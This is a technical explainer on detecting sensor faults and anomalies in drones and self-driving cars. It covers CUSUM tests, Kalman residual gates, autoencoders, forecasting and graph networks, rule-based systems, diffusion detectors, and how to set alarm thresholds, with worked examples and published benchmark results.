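Lowering this threshold to 0.6 makes the alarm faster, but aggressive manoeuvres can then force a landing. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* page for ground vehicles has a similar warning about hard turns and rough ground. Prediction accounts for most of a manoeuvre's effect on the readings, but some of it remains in the residuals.

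### Adding up small residuals

A gate tests each measurement separately, so an error that stays below the limit can last indefinitely. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds residuals over time. If *z*ₖ is the residual at sample *k* in standard deviations, the test computes

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − κ)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₖ exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance κ is a small amount subtracted at every step. In normal operation the residuals average zero, so the subtraction keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. A persistent error larger than κ makes it climb. A second sum with the sign of *z* reversed covers negative errors. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) applies this two-sided version to a vehicle's navigation residuals and restarts the test after each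 alarm.

Suppose a detector compares a barometer once a second with an altitude estimate that does not use the barometer. The residual normally has a standard deviation of 3 metres. As the barometer warms up, it drifts by 0.05 metres a second for a minute and then stays 3 metres wrong. With κ = 0.5 and *h* = 10, and leaving out the random noise, the sum develops like this:

| Time | Barometer error | Residual *z* | CUSUM |
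|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1.5 m | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40 s | 2.0 m | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 50 s | 2.5 m | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| 60 s | 3.0 m | 1.00 | 7.8 |
| 65 s | 3.0 m | 1.00 | 10.3 (alarm) |

The error never exceeds one standard deviation, so a reasonable single-sample limit would catch it only when noise pushes a reading over the limit, which takes much longer than detection with CUSUM. With independent Gaussian noise, the CUSUM settings above produce a false alarm about once every 20 hours. A single-sample limit with the same false alarm rate would be 4.3 standard deviations, and the faulty barometer's readings would cross it about once every 40 minutes. They would cross a limit of five standard deviations about once every nine hours.

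CUSUM also adds up the errors of an imperfect prediction. If the prediction is off by one standard deviation during a long turn, the sum grows by 0.5 per sample and passes 10 after 21 samples. *QUADFormer* (2024), a paper on detecting cyberattacks against drones, cites work that aimed to reduce CUSUM's false alarms during heavy manoeuvring. It also cites versions of CUSUM with a forgetting factor, which gives old residuals less weight.

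### Learning the response to commands in flight

A residual is only as good as the model behind it, and an accurate model of an aircraft is laborious to build. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019), in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, avoided the problem by learning a small model during each flight. It covers only the relation between a command *u*, such as the roll angle the autopilot asks for, and the measured response *y*:

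*ŷ*ₖ = *a*₁*y*ₖ₋₁ + … + *a*ₙ*y*ₖ₋ₙ + *b*₀*u*ₖ + … + *b*ₙ*u*ₖ₋ₙ.

The prediction *ŷ*ₖ is a weighted sum of the current command and the commands and responses from the last second (25 samples). The detector learns the weights by *recursive least squares*, adding the residual times a gain to the weights after each sample. The gain starts high, when the weights are very uncertain, and shrinks as they settle. The detector also keeps a running variance of the residuals and raises an alarm when a new residual is more than 4.5 standard deviations from normal.

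The researchers tested the method on 22 flights of a propeller aircraft with a two-metre wingspan, monitoring roll, pitch and the errors in both. In 17 of the flights they disabled the engine or a control surface in the air. (They later merged the recordings into the larger ALFA dataset.)

| Fault | Flights | Average time to detection | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine loses all power | 7 | 2.28 s | 3.37 s |
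| Rudder stuck to one side | 3 | 0.21 s | 0.25 s |
| Elevator stuck at zero | 2 | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| One or both ailerons stuck at zero | 4 | 3.31 s | 5.6 s |
| Rudder and ailerons stuck at zero | 1 | 3.48 s | 3.48 s |

The detector caught 15 of the 17 faults. It raised a false alarm in one of the five normal flights, and in one faulty flight it raised the alarm before the fault occurred. Aileron faults took longer to detect than rudder faults, probably because an aileron stuck at zero has no effect until the aircraft needs to roll, whereas a rudder stuck to one side turns the aircraft at once.

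Two false alarms in 29 minutes of flight are about as many as the threshold should produce. Four signals at 25 samples a second give 100 readings every second, each of which could trigger a false alarm. If the signals were independent and Gaussian, a limit of 4.5 standard deviations would produce an average of one false alarm every 25 minutes.

The method needs at least eight seconds of data before it can detect anything. Keipour and colleagues also warn that it may miss gradual faults, because the model keeps learning and can adapt to them. Long stretches of steady flight are a problem too, because commands that hardly change contain little information about the response. All the faults in the experiment were in the engine or control surfaces. A frozen attitude sensor would disrupt the same relation between command and response, but the experiment did not include one.

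### Learning from a fleet of delivery drones

An operator with many similar drones can train one model on all their past flights. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Self-flying Delivery Drones* (Sidahmed and Jones, 2020), a Google study, reports such a model, trained on 100 million measurements from 5,000 real flights by drones that take off vertically and cruise on wings. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for autonomous vehicles*, a patent from Wing Aviation, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes the method.

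The model predicts the drone's linear and angular acceleration from its current state **x** and its control commands **u**. The prediction is **W**φ(**x**, **u**), where φ is a fixed set of functions and **W** is a matrix of learned weights. The squared residual measures how unexpected the drone's acceleration was at each moment, and a flight's anomaly score is the average squared residual over the flight.

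The training data included some unlabelled abnormal flights. With ordinary least squares, a single sufficiently corrupt flight can ruin the fit. The Google method therefore alternates between fitting **W** to the flights and reducing the weight of those with the largest average residuals. The tested version retained about three quarters of the flights, so it could tolerate corruption in up to about a quarter of them. Like FastMCD, it may also discard rare but normal data.

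Wing Aviation tested the detector on 5,000 missions flown after the training data ended. About 12% of them had at least one of three kinds of anomaly:

- The flight dynamics were abnormal, for example because engineers had deliberately disabled an actuator.
- The wind exceeded 10 metres a second.
- A basic statistic, such as the error in following the planned path, was more than three standard deviations from the training average.

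The area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate exceeded 0.90, so a randomly chosen anomalous flight had a more than 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This is strong evidence that the score works across real weather, payloads and vehicle types. It is weaker evidence of how well the detector finds faults that simpler checks miss, because high wind is not a fault and the third kind of anomaly comes from a simple three-sigma test.

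Averaging over a whole flight also suits maintenance better than emergencies. If the squared residual rises to ten times its normal level for three seconds of a five-minute flight, the average goes up by only 9%. The patent also describes scoring part of a flight while the drone is still in the air, where a short fault would raise the average more.

### Checking values inside the software

Errors can arise after the sensors take their readings. Radiation or voltage noise can flip a bit in a drone's processor and change a number without crashing the program. In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) injected such errors into a simulated drone and monitored the values passed between its perception, planning and control software, including the estimated time to a collision, waypoint coordinates and planned velocity.

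The detector simply predicts that each value will change about as much as it usually does. It computes a z-score for each change from a running mean and standard deviation, and when the z-score exceeds a set limit, the software repeats the computation for that stage. The researchers compared this Gaussian check with an *autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns how all the monitored values normally vary together. The table shows the share of flights that succeeded. Each environment had 100 flights in the error-free column and 300 in each of the other columns.

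| Environment | No errors | Errors, no detector | Errors, Gaussian check | Errors, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 83% | 84.7% |

The Gaussian check recovered between 74% and 89.6% of the lost success rate, and the autoencoder between 92% and 100%. Hsiao and colleagues attribute the difference to separate limits, which usually miss a corrupted value that is still within its normal range. This is plausible, but the autoencoder's advantage is about 11 flights out of 1,200, which could be chance. For both methods, the remaining gap in success rate was largest, or close to it, among dense obstacles. The drone manoeuvres more there, which widens the range of normal changes and lets more errors through.

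False alarms waste little time in this design. Recomputing the drone's map of obstacles takes about 289 milliseconds, computing a new trajectory takes about 83 milliseconds, and the Gaussian method added at most 2.2% to the computing time. A designer can therefore set a much lower threshold than if an alarm made the drone land.

### Wrong noise settings and divergence

A gate depends on the noise levels engineers enter into the filter. If the residuals vary twice as much as the filter expects, a five-sigma gate acts like a 2.5-sigma gate and rejects 1.2% of good measurements instead of fewer than one in a million. If they vary half as much, it acts like a ten-sigma gate and lets large errors through. Kabaoglu and Sariel point out that the right noise levels are hard to find, because noise changes over time and with calibration, and manufacturers often publish only average values or none at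 all.

Wrong settings can also make a filter *diverge*, meaning its estimate moves away from the true state and the measurements no longer bring it back. If the filter underestimates its error, it makes smaller corrections and narrows its gates. The estimate then drifts further, the residuals grow, and the filter rejects good measurements that could have corrected the estimate. A poor starting estimate or an inaccurate motion model can start the same process.

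On PX4 drones, the height estimate most often diverges because vibration corrupts the IMU data. The barometer and GPS then appear wrong, although both are working. PX4's documentation recommends mounting the autopilot on vibration isolators. If that is not enough, users can double the gate for the main height sensor and raise the assumed accelerometer noise, but this makes the filter more sensitive to errors in barometric pressure and GPS vertical velocity.

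### Faults that the filter hides

The filter moves its estimate towards every measurement that passes the gate, including faulty ones. In the Kalman filter example, each accepted barometer reading moves the estimate by a fifth of the residual. If the barometer drifts by *r* metres a second and is the only sensor correcting the altitude, the residual grows to *r*/0.2 metres, where the correction matches the drift. A drift of 0.05 metres a second produces a steady residual of 0.25 metres, or 0.11 standard deviations. After ten minutes the barometer is wrong by 30 metres, and the altitude estimate is wrong by the same amount to within a quarter of a metre.

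CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would not detect this either, because the residual is too small. The barometer would have to drift by more than 2.2 metres a second for the residual to reach the five-sigma gate. This is why the CUSUM example compared the barometer with an estimate that did not use its readings.

Experiments with satellite navigation show the same weakness. *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Information Fusion Method for Integrated Navigation Systems* reports that a chi-square test on the residuals caught abrupt faults quickly but took longer to identify gradual ones. During the delay, inaccurate measurements entered the estimate and increased its position and velocity errors.

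### Faults that the controller hides

The flight controller can also hide a fault, because it corrects for disturbances to keep the vehicle on course. In *Robust Fault Estimation Using the Intermediate Observer*, a quadcopter was hovering at 3.8 metres when all four motors lost 30% of their effectiveness. The drone lost some height but did not move sideways, and the controller recovered by increasing the motor commands. A detector that monitored only position and attitude would have registered a brief dip and then an ordinary hover.

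The compensation works only up to a point. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* describes real flights of a quadcopter with damaged propellers. At 10% damage, it flew almost exactly as it did with intact propellers. At 15%, it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at around 30% it did so consistently. Before the failure, the correlation between successive samples rose as the damage increased.

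A detector's ability to find such a fault depends on which command it uses to compute the residual. Keipour and colleagues compared the commanded roll angle with the measured one. If an aileron loses part of its effect and the controller moves it further to compensate, the aircraft still reaches the commanded angle and the residual stays small. Comparing the aileron's position with the resulting roll rate would expose the fault, because the same aileron movement produces a slower roll.

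For the hovering quadcopter, the equivalent check compares motor commands with acceleration. If thrust is proportional to the command, motors that have lost 30% of their effectiveness need commands about 1.43 times as large (1/0.7) to hold the drone up. A payload that makes the drone 43% heavier requires the same increase, so the detector also needs the drone's weight as an input.

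## Detectors that learn normal operation with neural networks and rules

The Mahalanobis distance describes normal readings with a single ellipse, and a Kalman filter predicts them from equations that engineers write. Other detectors learn what normal readings look like from recorded flights. They can handle readings that fall into separate groups, such as those from hovering and cruising, and nonlinear relations between sensors.

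### Isolation and local density

An *isolation forest* measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest. To build one tree, the algorithm draws a sample of past readings, often 256, picks a sensor at random and divides the sample at a random value of that sensor. It keeps dividing each part until every reading is alone. If a new reading needs *h* splits on average over many trees, its score is

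*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *c* is the typical number of splits for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 readings. A reading that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only four scores 0.76.

The method doesn't need a covariance matrix or Gaussian data. The speed of 7.5 metres a second, which got the lowest possible z-score, lies in a gap between hovering and cruising speeds, so a few splits isolate it. However, each split uses only one sensor, so a tree can recognise that two altimeters disagree only if it splits on both. With 55 sensors and ten splits, the chance that it does so is about 2.6%.

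The *local outlier factor*, which Khalastchi and colleagues used for comparison, is roughly the distance from a new reading to its nearest past readings, divided by the distance from those readings to their own neighbours. Normal readings score about 1. If the new reading is a speed of 7.5 metres a second, the closest past speeds are 5 metres a second away, and each of those is 0.1 from its own neighbours, the score is about 50. Because the comparison is local, one threshold can work both for hovering, where the speed hardly varies, and for cruising, where it varies more. However, the detector has to store past readings and search them at every new sample.

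### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and then rebuilds the readings from the code. Engineers train it on normal flights, where it learns to use the relations between sensors to compress the readings. When a fault breaks those relations, the rebuilt readings no longer match the real ones. The anomaly score is the *reconstruction error*, usually the sum or average of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt readings.

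For example, a very simple autoencoder for two altimeters whose readings have a correlation of 0.9 can store the average of their z-scores as its code and return that average for both. The table compares its reconstruction error with the squared Mahalanobis distance *D*².

| Altimeter z-scores | Code | Rebuilt z-scores | Reconstruction error | *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 and +1.5 | 1.5 | +1.5 and +1.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
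| +1.5 and −1.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 | 45 |
| +50 and +50 | 50 | +50 and +50 | 0 | 2,632 |

The reconstruction error averages 0.1 in normal flight, so the disagreeing pair in the second row scores 45 times the average. This autoencoder is equivalent to *principal component analysis* (PCA), which rebuilds readings from a few weighted sums. A neural network can also learn curved relations, such as the one between motor speed and thrust.

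The code has to be small. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) points out that a network that could copy its input would rebuild everything perfectly and detect nothing. The tutorial trains a network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, then tests it on 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe gets the highest reconstruction error.

In *Data-driven Anomaly Detection for Quadcopter UAV Indoor Flight Platform*, Li, Liew and colleagues compared PCA with autoencoders on a real drone. They trained each method on three normal flights of one to two minutes, compressing 205 quantities into 60. On three flights with an unbalanced propeller, the autoencoder had larger errors than PCA in the four motor outputs. Both reacted clearly in the first two flights, but only the autoencoder did in the third. A variational autoencoder, which encodes the readings as a probability distribution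 instead of fixed numbers, behaved much like PCA.

Li and colleagues present these results as a starting point for other researchers and give no detection or false alarm rates. They expect most detectors to detect the damaged propellers, because the damage changed many readings for the whole flight. They also found that some PCA components followed slow trends, which they attribute to battery use and rising temperature. With so few training flights, a detector could flag an unusually warm day as a fault.

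### Why an autoencoder can miss an obvious anomaly

The last row of the altimeter table shows a serious weakness. Both altimeters read 50 standard deviations too high, perhaps because of a leak in a shared pressure line, yet the reconstruction error is zero. The autoencoder learned that the two readings are equal, and they still are. It did not learn which altitudes are normal, because training only minimises the error on normal readings and does not penalise a low error on abnormal ones.

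Larger networks can fail in the same way. Many use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far from the training data, such a network's output changes linearly with its input, and in some directions it can reproduce the input closely. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows, both in theory and in experiments on real data, that this can leave anomalies completely undetected. It also describes anomalies that go undetected because their codes lie where the codes of two normal classes meet. A drone flying at a speed between hovering and cruising could be such a case.

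One remedy is to score the code as well as the reconstruction error. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the codes of normal data. In the altimeter example, a code of 50 would fall far outside that distribution and raise an alarm.

### Forecasts and sensor graphs

A forecasting network predicts the next readings from recent ones, and the prediction error is the anomaly score. The network is usually a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, which carries a summary of earlier readings from one sample to the next. This method is similar to the residual check in a Kalman filter, but the network learns the vehicle's behaviour from data instead of using equations of motion.

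A frozen sensor can be hard to detect because its readings can be easy to forecast. Suppose a drone climbs at 1 metre a second, takes ten samples a second, and its altimeter freezes at 40 metres. If the network has learned to add 0.1 metres to the last reading, it predicts 40.1 metres at every step. The forecast error stays at 0.1 metres, less than the altimeter's ordinary noise, however far the drone climbs.

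A *graph network* makes more use of the other sensors. Each sensor is a node, and the network learns which nodes are related and how strongly. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe one, the Graph Deviation Network, which learns these relations from normal data and checks for unexpected changes in them. If the graph predicts the altimeter reading mainly from the GPS altitude, the prediction error grows during the climb and reaches 20 metres when the GPS reads 60 metres.

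### Rules combined with five voting models

A rule can express a relation directly, in a form an operator can read. Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025) combined rules with unsupervised models, which learn without fault labels, in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*. They built their system, RADD, for the ArduPilot autopilot and tested it in the Gazebo flight simulator.

RADD divides a mission into initialisation, take-off, the mission itself, the return and the landing, because many relations hold in only one phase. For example, throttle should be zero during initialisation but not during take-off. The researchers used the Apriori algorithm to search 30 sets of flight logs for ranges of values that frequently occur together. They accepted a phase rule if it held for at least 99% of the samples, after examining the exceptions. They also added rules from drone experts, such as treating a delay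 of more than two seconds between a command and the drone's response as abnormal, which brought the total to 44 rules.

Five models check the same readings. K-means, DBSCAN and OPTICS group similar readings into clusters, the local outlier factor compares densities, and a support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data. RADD raises an alarm if the drone breaks any rule or if at least three of the five models flag an anomaly.

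The researchers compared RADD with an LSTM forecasting detector from earlier work, using limits of two and three standard deviations. The table gives the percentage of samples each detector flagged. The first row shows false alarms. Every sample in the other rows is abnormal, so those figures are detection rates.

| Simulated condition | Rules only | Models only | RADD | LSTM, 2σ | LSTM, 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
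| Normal flight on random routes | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 37.8 | 13.0 |
| Strong wind, drone crashes | 99.4 | 75.1 | 99.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Weaker wind, mission completed | 96.9 | 1.2 | 96.9 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Actuator at 70% of capacity | 28.1 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 36.6 | 15.7 |
| Roll reading stuck at 180° | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Barometer reading stuck at 0 | 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 26.4 | 10.4 |
| Engine shut off, drone crashes | 98.6 | 91.9 | 98.6 | 94.5 | 5.3 |

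Averaged over the six abnormal conditions, the rules alone detected 87.2% of samples, and adding the models raised this to 93.8%. The whole gain came from the weakened actuator condition, in which the drone became slightly unstable but few readings left their permitted ranges. Together, the rules and models falsely flagged 2.3% of normal samples in the main results and 2.9% in the comparison with the LSTM.

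The perfect scores for sensor faults are weak evidence, because both faults were easy to detect. A roll of 180 degrees means the drone is upside down, which any sensible limit on roll would catch. The barometer fault set a status value to 0, and one of the rules requires that value to be 1. A barometer that froze at a plausible altitude while its status stayed at 1 would not break this rule.

In the weaker wind, RADD flagged 97% of the samples from a mission that the drone completed. Tan and colleagues used wind as a substitute for faults that make a drone unstable, but an operator who flies in windy places might regard most of those alarms as false. For that operator, the ranges would need to come from windy flights too.

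One of the five models, the local outlier factor, flagged 87% of normal samples as anomalies. The random routes probably explain this. The researchers trained the models on raw readings, including position, from a mission that always used the same four waypoints, so a normal flight elsewhere looks abnormal. Khalastchi's tests showed the same weakness on raw readings.

Voting did not always improve on the best single model. OPTICS raised no false alarms and, in both wind conditions, had a higher detection rate than the vote for the actuator and the barometer. But it missed the engine failure completely, while the vote detected 92% of it.

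The LSTM's poor results suggest that it had not learned normal flight on these routes. With the three-sigma limit, it flagged 13% of normal samples but less than 13% of abnormal samples in four of the six conditions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how forecasting networks perform with enough varied training data.

RADD's rules also help people understand an alarm. In a test with 20 computer science students, 18 identified the abnormal behaviour when they saw the broken rules, compared with three when they saw the raw data.

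### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* is a network that learns to recognise noise added to data. Image generators use such models to turn pure noise into a picture over many steps. Gong, Du and You (2025), in *Diffuse to Detect*, use a single step to detect anomalies in drone data. The detector adds a little random noise *ε* to a reading *x*,

*x*₁ = √*α* · *x* + √(1 − *α*) · *ε*,

where *α* is slightly less than 1. The network then estimates the noise from *x*₁ and the recent readings. It learned to do this on normal data, so its estimate follows a different pattern when the reading is abnormal.

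A single Gaussian sensor shows why this works. If *x* is the sensor's z-score and *α* = 0.99, then *x*₁ = 0.995*x* + 0.1*ε*, and the best possible estimate of the noise *ε* is 0.1*x*₁. The estimate is about 0.1 for a reading of 1 and about 1 for a reading of 10, so in this case the diffusion model has just recovered the z-score. More generally, Gong and colleagues show that the estimated noise is proportional to how steeply the log-probability of normal readings changes at that point. The network can therefore be useful when no simple formula describes the shape of the normal data.

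One version of the detector scores the estimated noise by comparing it with estimates stored from normal flights, using nearest neighbours, a density estimate or an isolation forest. The other scores it with a second neural network, which is faster on large datasets but harder to interpret. Both versions represent the drone's sensors as a graph with learned connections.

The researchers tested both versions on ALFA, the collection of 47 flights by Keipour and colleagues with deliberate engine and control-surface faults, and on BASiC, another collection of 70 flights. They report the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, another name for the detection rate:

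F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The version with stored estimates scored 0.990 on ALFA and 0.965 on BASiC, and the version with a second network scored 0.981 and 0.944. An earlier Transformer, a network that weighs the relevance of different parts of its input, scored 0.893 and 0.698. On BASiC, the Transformer detected every fault, but only 54% of its alarms were correct.

The simplest method in the comparison, the baseline published with ALFA, scored 0.812. Gong and colleagues did not test an isolation forest or a nearest-neighbour score directly on the sensor readings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the diffusion model. They also removed the first 20 seconds of each ALFA flight, when take-off makes the readings unstable, and gave credit for alarms close in time to a fault, which makes the results hard to compare with others.

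### Combining a graph, a forecast and a reconstruction

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, combine several of these methods in one detector:

1. **Divide the flight into windows.** Each window covers four seconds and contains 40 samples of 48 quantities. These include 31 telemetry values, such as airspeed and engine speed, and seven physical residuals.
2. **Find patterns over time.** A temporal convolutional network applies filters of several lengths, so it can pick up both a sudden jump and a slow drift within the window.
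3. **Relate the sensors.** A graph network combines connections that stay the same in every window with connections it recalculates from the current readings. The relations can therefore change when the aircraft goes from a climb to a turn.
4. **Forecast and rebuild.** A Transformer produces a prediction error *e*, and a variational autoencoder produces a reconstruction probability *P*, which is low for unfamiliar readings.
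5. **Calculate the score.** The anomaly score is *e*/*P*, so a poor forecast and an improbable reconstruction both raise it. The researchers set the threshold on separate validation flights.

They trained and evaluated the detector using the fault labels of 46 ALFA flights, and tested it on flights not used in training. The table compares it with five of the 11 alternatives. *Average precision* is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it does not depend on a single threshold.

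| Detector | Average precision | Windows detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGTV | 0.976 | 90.2% | 0.920 |
| DAGMM (autoencoder with Gaussian mixture) | 0.963 | 85.8% | 0.898 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.972 | 80.5% | 0.880 |
| LSTM | 0.947 | 81.1% | 0.879 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.956 | 72.1% | 0.822 |
| LSTM with variational autoencoder | 0.768 | 51.9% | 0.606 |

TGTV came first on every measure, but LightGBM, which uses decision trees, was only 0.004 behind in average precision. Since LightGBM ranks the windows almost as well, lowering its threshold might close much of the gap in detected windows. The scores imply that about 97% of the windows LightGBM flagged were faulty, compared with 94% for TGTV, so there is some room to lower the threshold.

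Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed. The F1 score fell to 0.548 without the graph network, 0.533 without the Transformer and 0.526 without the convolutional network. These reduced versions did worse than every other detector in the table, including the plain LSTM. That suggests they were badly tuned, so the experiment does not show that a good detector needs all three parts.

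A large language model then diagnoses the whole flight from the anomaly scores, the sensor relations, the flight conditions and an estimate of how much each sensor and time segment contributed. For whole flights, the system detected 94.3% of faults, with an F1 score of 0.944. Fixed numerical rules without the language model detected 90.2%, with an F1 score of 0.910. ALFA has only 36 faulty flights, so even if the test had included them all, the gain in detection would be about one and a half flights. A language model without the structured evidence did worse than the rules, with an F1 score of 0.794. Wang and colleagues intend the system for reviewing flights after landing and leave in-flight use to future work.

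### Anomalies that nobody staged

ALFA's faults are abrupt and deliberate, which makes them easier to detect than many natural ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AeroTSBoost*, using 1,389 of the real drone logs that Kabaoglu and Sariel collected. Their detector summarises each of 87 quantities over 9.6 seconds with 18 simple statistics, such as the mean, the range and the change from start to end. LightGBM then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these statistics indicate an anomaly.

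In the test below, the detectors learned from the earlier part of each flight and scored a later part, with a gap between the two so that no window overlapped both. Scoring windows at random gives an average precision about equal to the share of abnormal windows, which is 7% in the whole dataset.

| Detector | Learns from fault labels? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| AeroTSBoost | Yes | 0.607 |
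| AeroTSBoost with fewer statistics | Yes | 0.578 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.548 |
| Linear classifier | Yes | 0.183 |
| Isolation forest | No | 0.158 |
| CATCH (frequency patterns) | No | 0.147 |
| LSTM autoencoder | No | 0.145 |
| xLSTMAD (recurrent network) | No | 0.142 |
| PCA | No | 0.138 |
| GCAD (relations between sensors) | No | 0.111 |

None of the neural networks beat the isolation forest, and PCA scored slightly below it. On flights not used in training, the decision trees again scored highest. AeroTSBoost had an average precision of 0.639, compared with 0.212 for CATCH and 0.191 for PCA.

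Labels made a much bigger difference than the type of network, although the linear classifier's results show that labels alone are not enough. An operator with hundreds of labelled anomalies should probably train decision trees on them. The result is weaker evidence about new kinds of fault, because the training and test data contain the same broad classes of anomaly. A detector that learns normal operation is still useful as a second check for such faults.

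AeroTSBoost's scores depend heavily on the dataset. It reached an average precision of 0.926 on unseen ALFA flights, partly because 18% of the ALFA windows are abnormal, which raises any detector's score. A result above 0.9 on ALFA is a poor guide to performance on everyday drone flights.

### Detectors for driving images

For self-driving cars, much of the evidence comes from camera images. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) describes the main approaches. Density-based detectors estimate how probable an image is under the training data, and distance-based ones measure how far its features lie from those of the training images. A neural network extracts these features as numbers, so detectors can use the Mahalanobis distance on them as they do on sensor readings. Reconstruction-based detectors use an autoencoder or a similar network.

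A benchmark presented in April 2026 compared nine widely used detectors on simulated and real driving images. It included these three families as well as detectors based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Software altered the images to imitate three kinds of weather and to carry out four adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a neural network.

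Distance-based detectors performed best overall and were the most consistent across datasets and conditions, with density-based detectors close behind. The reconstruction-based and adversarial-network detectors were less reliable, especially under attack and in complex conditions. One possible reason is that fog removes detail from an image, which can make the image easier for an autoencoder to rebuild. The detectors were ranked on artificially altered images, so real fog or a dirty lens could change the ranking.

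Some detectors monitor the car's own perception network instead of using a separate one. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a simple version that records the range of each internal value during training and flags any value outside it. Like separate limits on each sensor, this can miss an abnormal combination of values that are each normal. Another version looks for objects that a lidar-based detector has missed, and works better with values from the detector's early layers than from its last. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk, and that monitoring internal values often takes a lot of computing power.

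### Computing power and delay on a small drone

A neural network can be fast enough to run on a drone. Li and colleagues' autoencoder takes about 429,000 multiplications per sample, or 3.4 million a second at their rate of eight samples a second. A small onboard computer such as a Raspberry Pi can do billions a second. Computing the Mahalanobis distance for the same 205 quantities takes about a tenth as many multiplications as the autoencoder.

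Methods that reuse their training data for every sample can be much slower. Tan and colleagues ran RADD on a Raspberry Pi 4, where it took about 1.3 seconds to process each sample. OPTICS took 1.25 seconds of that because it clusters all the training data again with each new reading. The other four models took between 10 and 20 milliseconds each, and the rules took almost no time. At ten samples a second, the full system could check only one sample in 13.

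The researchers consider 1.3 seconds acceptable for warning an operator. That is long for an automatic response, since in that time a drone cruising at 15 metres a second covers about 20 metres and a multirotor without thrust falls about 8 metres. Gong and colleagues ran their diffusion detector on a workstation with a 48-gigabyte graphics card and give no timings for drone hardware. A single step takes far less computation than the many steps needed to generate an image, but that does not show how fast the detector would run on a drone.

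Scoring data in windows adds a delay that a faster processor cannot remove. TGTV scores a four-second window every half second, so at most an eighth of the first window containing a new fault is abnormal. A weak fault may have to fill more of the window before the score crosses the threshold. Waiting for repeated alarms also adds a delay. Tan and colleagues found that most of RADD's false alarms were isolated samples, which a system could suppress by requiring several abnormal samples in a row. At 1.3 seconds per sample, waiting for three would take 3.9 seconds, and the drone would fly almost 60 metres before the alarm.

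## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring performance

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes a detector miss more faults. Suppose a detector's anomaly score is Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal flight, and a fault raises the mean to 4. At ten samples a second, four possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Faulty samples flagged | Normal samples flagged | Normal samples flagged per hour |
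|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 819 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 0.13% | 49 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.003% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 0.00003% | 0.01 |

If the fault lasts, the detector has many chances to catch it. Even at a threshold of 5, it takes about six samples on average, or 0.6 seconds, to detect the fault if the noise is independent between samples. It could miss a brief fault, or one that raises the score less.

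### False alarms per hour and per flight

A false alarm rate can look low per sample and still be too high for daily operation. At ten samples a second, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal samples flags 36 an hour. Khalastchi and colleagues' detector, with a false alarm rate of 6.4% at four samples a second, would flag about 920 an hour. The number of separate alarms is usually smaller, because a single gust can push many consecutive samples over the threshold.

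The operator of a large fleet also needs to know how many of the flagged flights have a fault. Suppose one flight in 500 has a fault, and the detector flags 95% of faulty flights and 5% of normal ones. Out of 10,000 flights, 20 have a fault and the detector flags 19 of them. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 normal flights. Only 19 of the 518 flagged flights, or 3.7%, have a fault.

Better detection would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real faults. Catching all 20 faults would raise it to 3.9%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.2% of normal flights would raise it to 49%.

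### Ways to set the threshold

The quickest way to set the threshold is with a Gaussian formula, such as the mean of the scores on normal data plus three standard deviations. This gives the intended false alarm rate only if the scores are Gaussian, and scores from real flights often are not.

Formulas that combine several sensors can also fail because the sensors depend on each other. *M2AD* (Alnegheimish, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a detector for industrial machines. For each sensor, the detector calculates a p-value, the probability in normal operation of a prediction error at least as extreme as the one observed. It then sums −2 ln *p* over all the sensors. If the sensors are independent, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per sensor.

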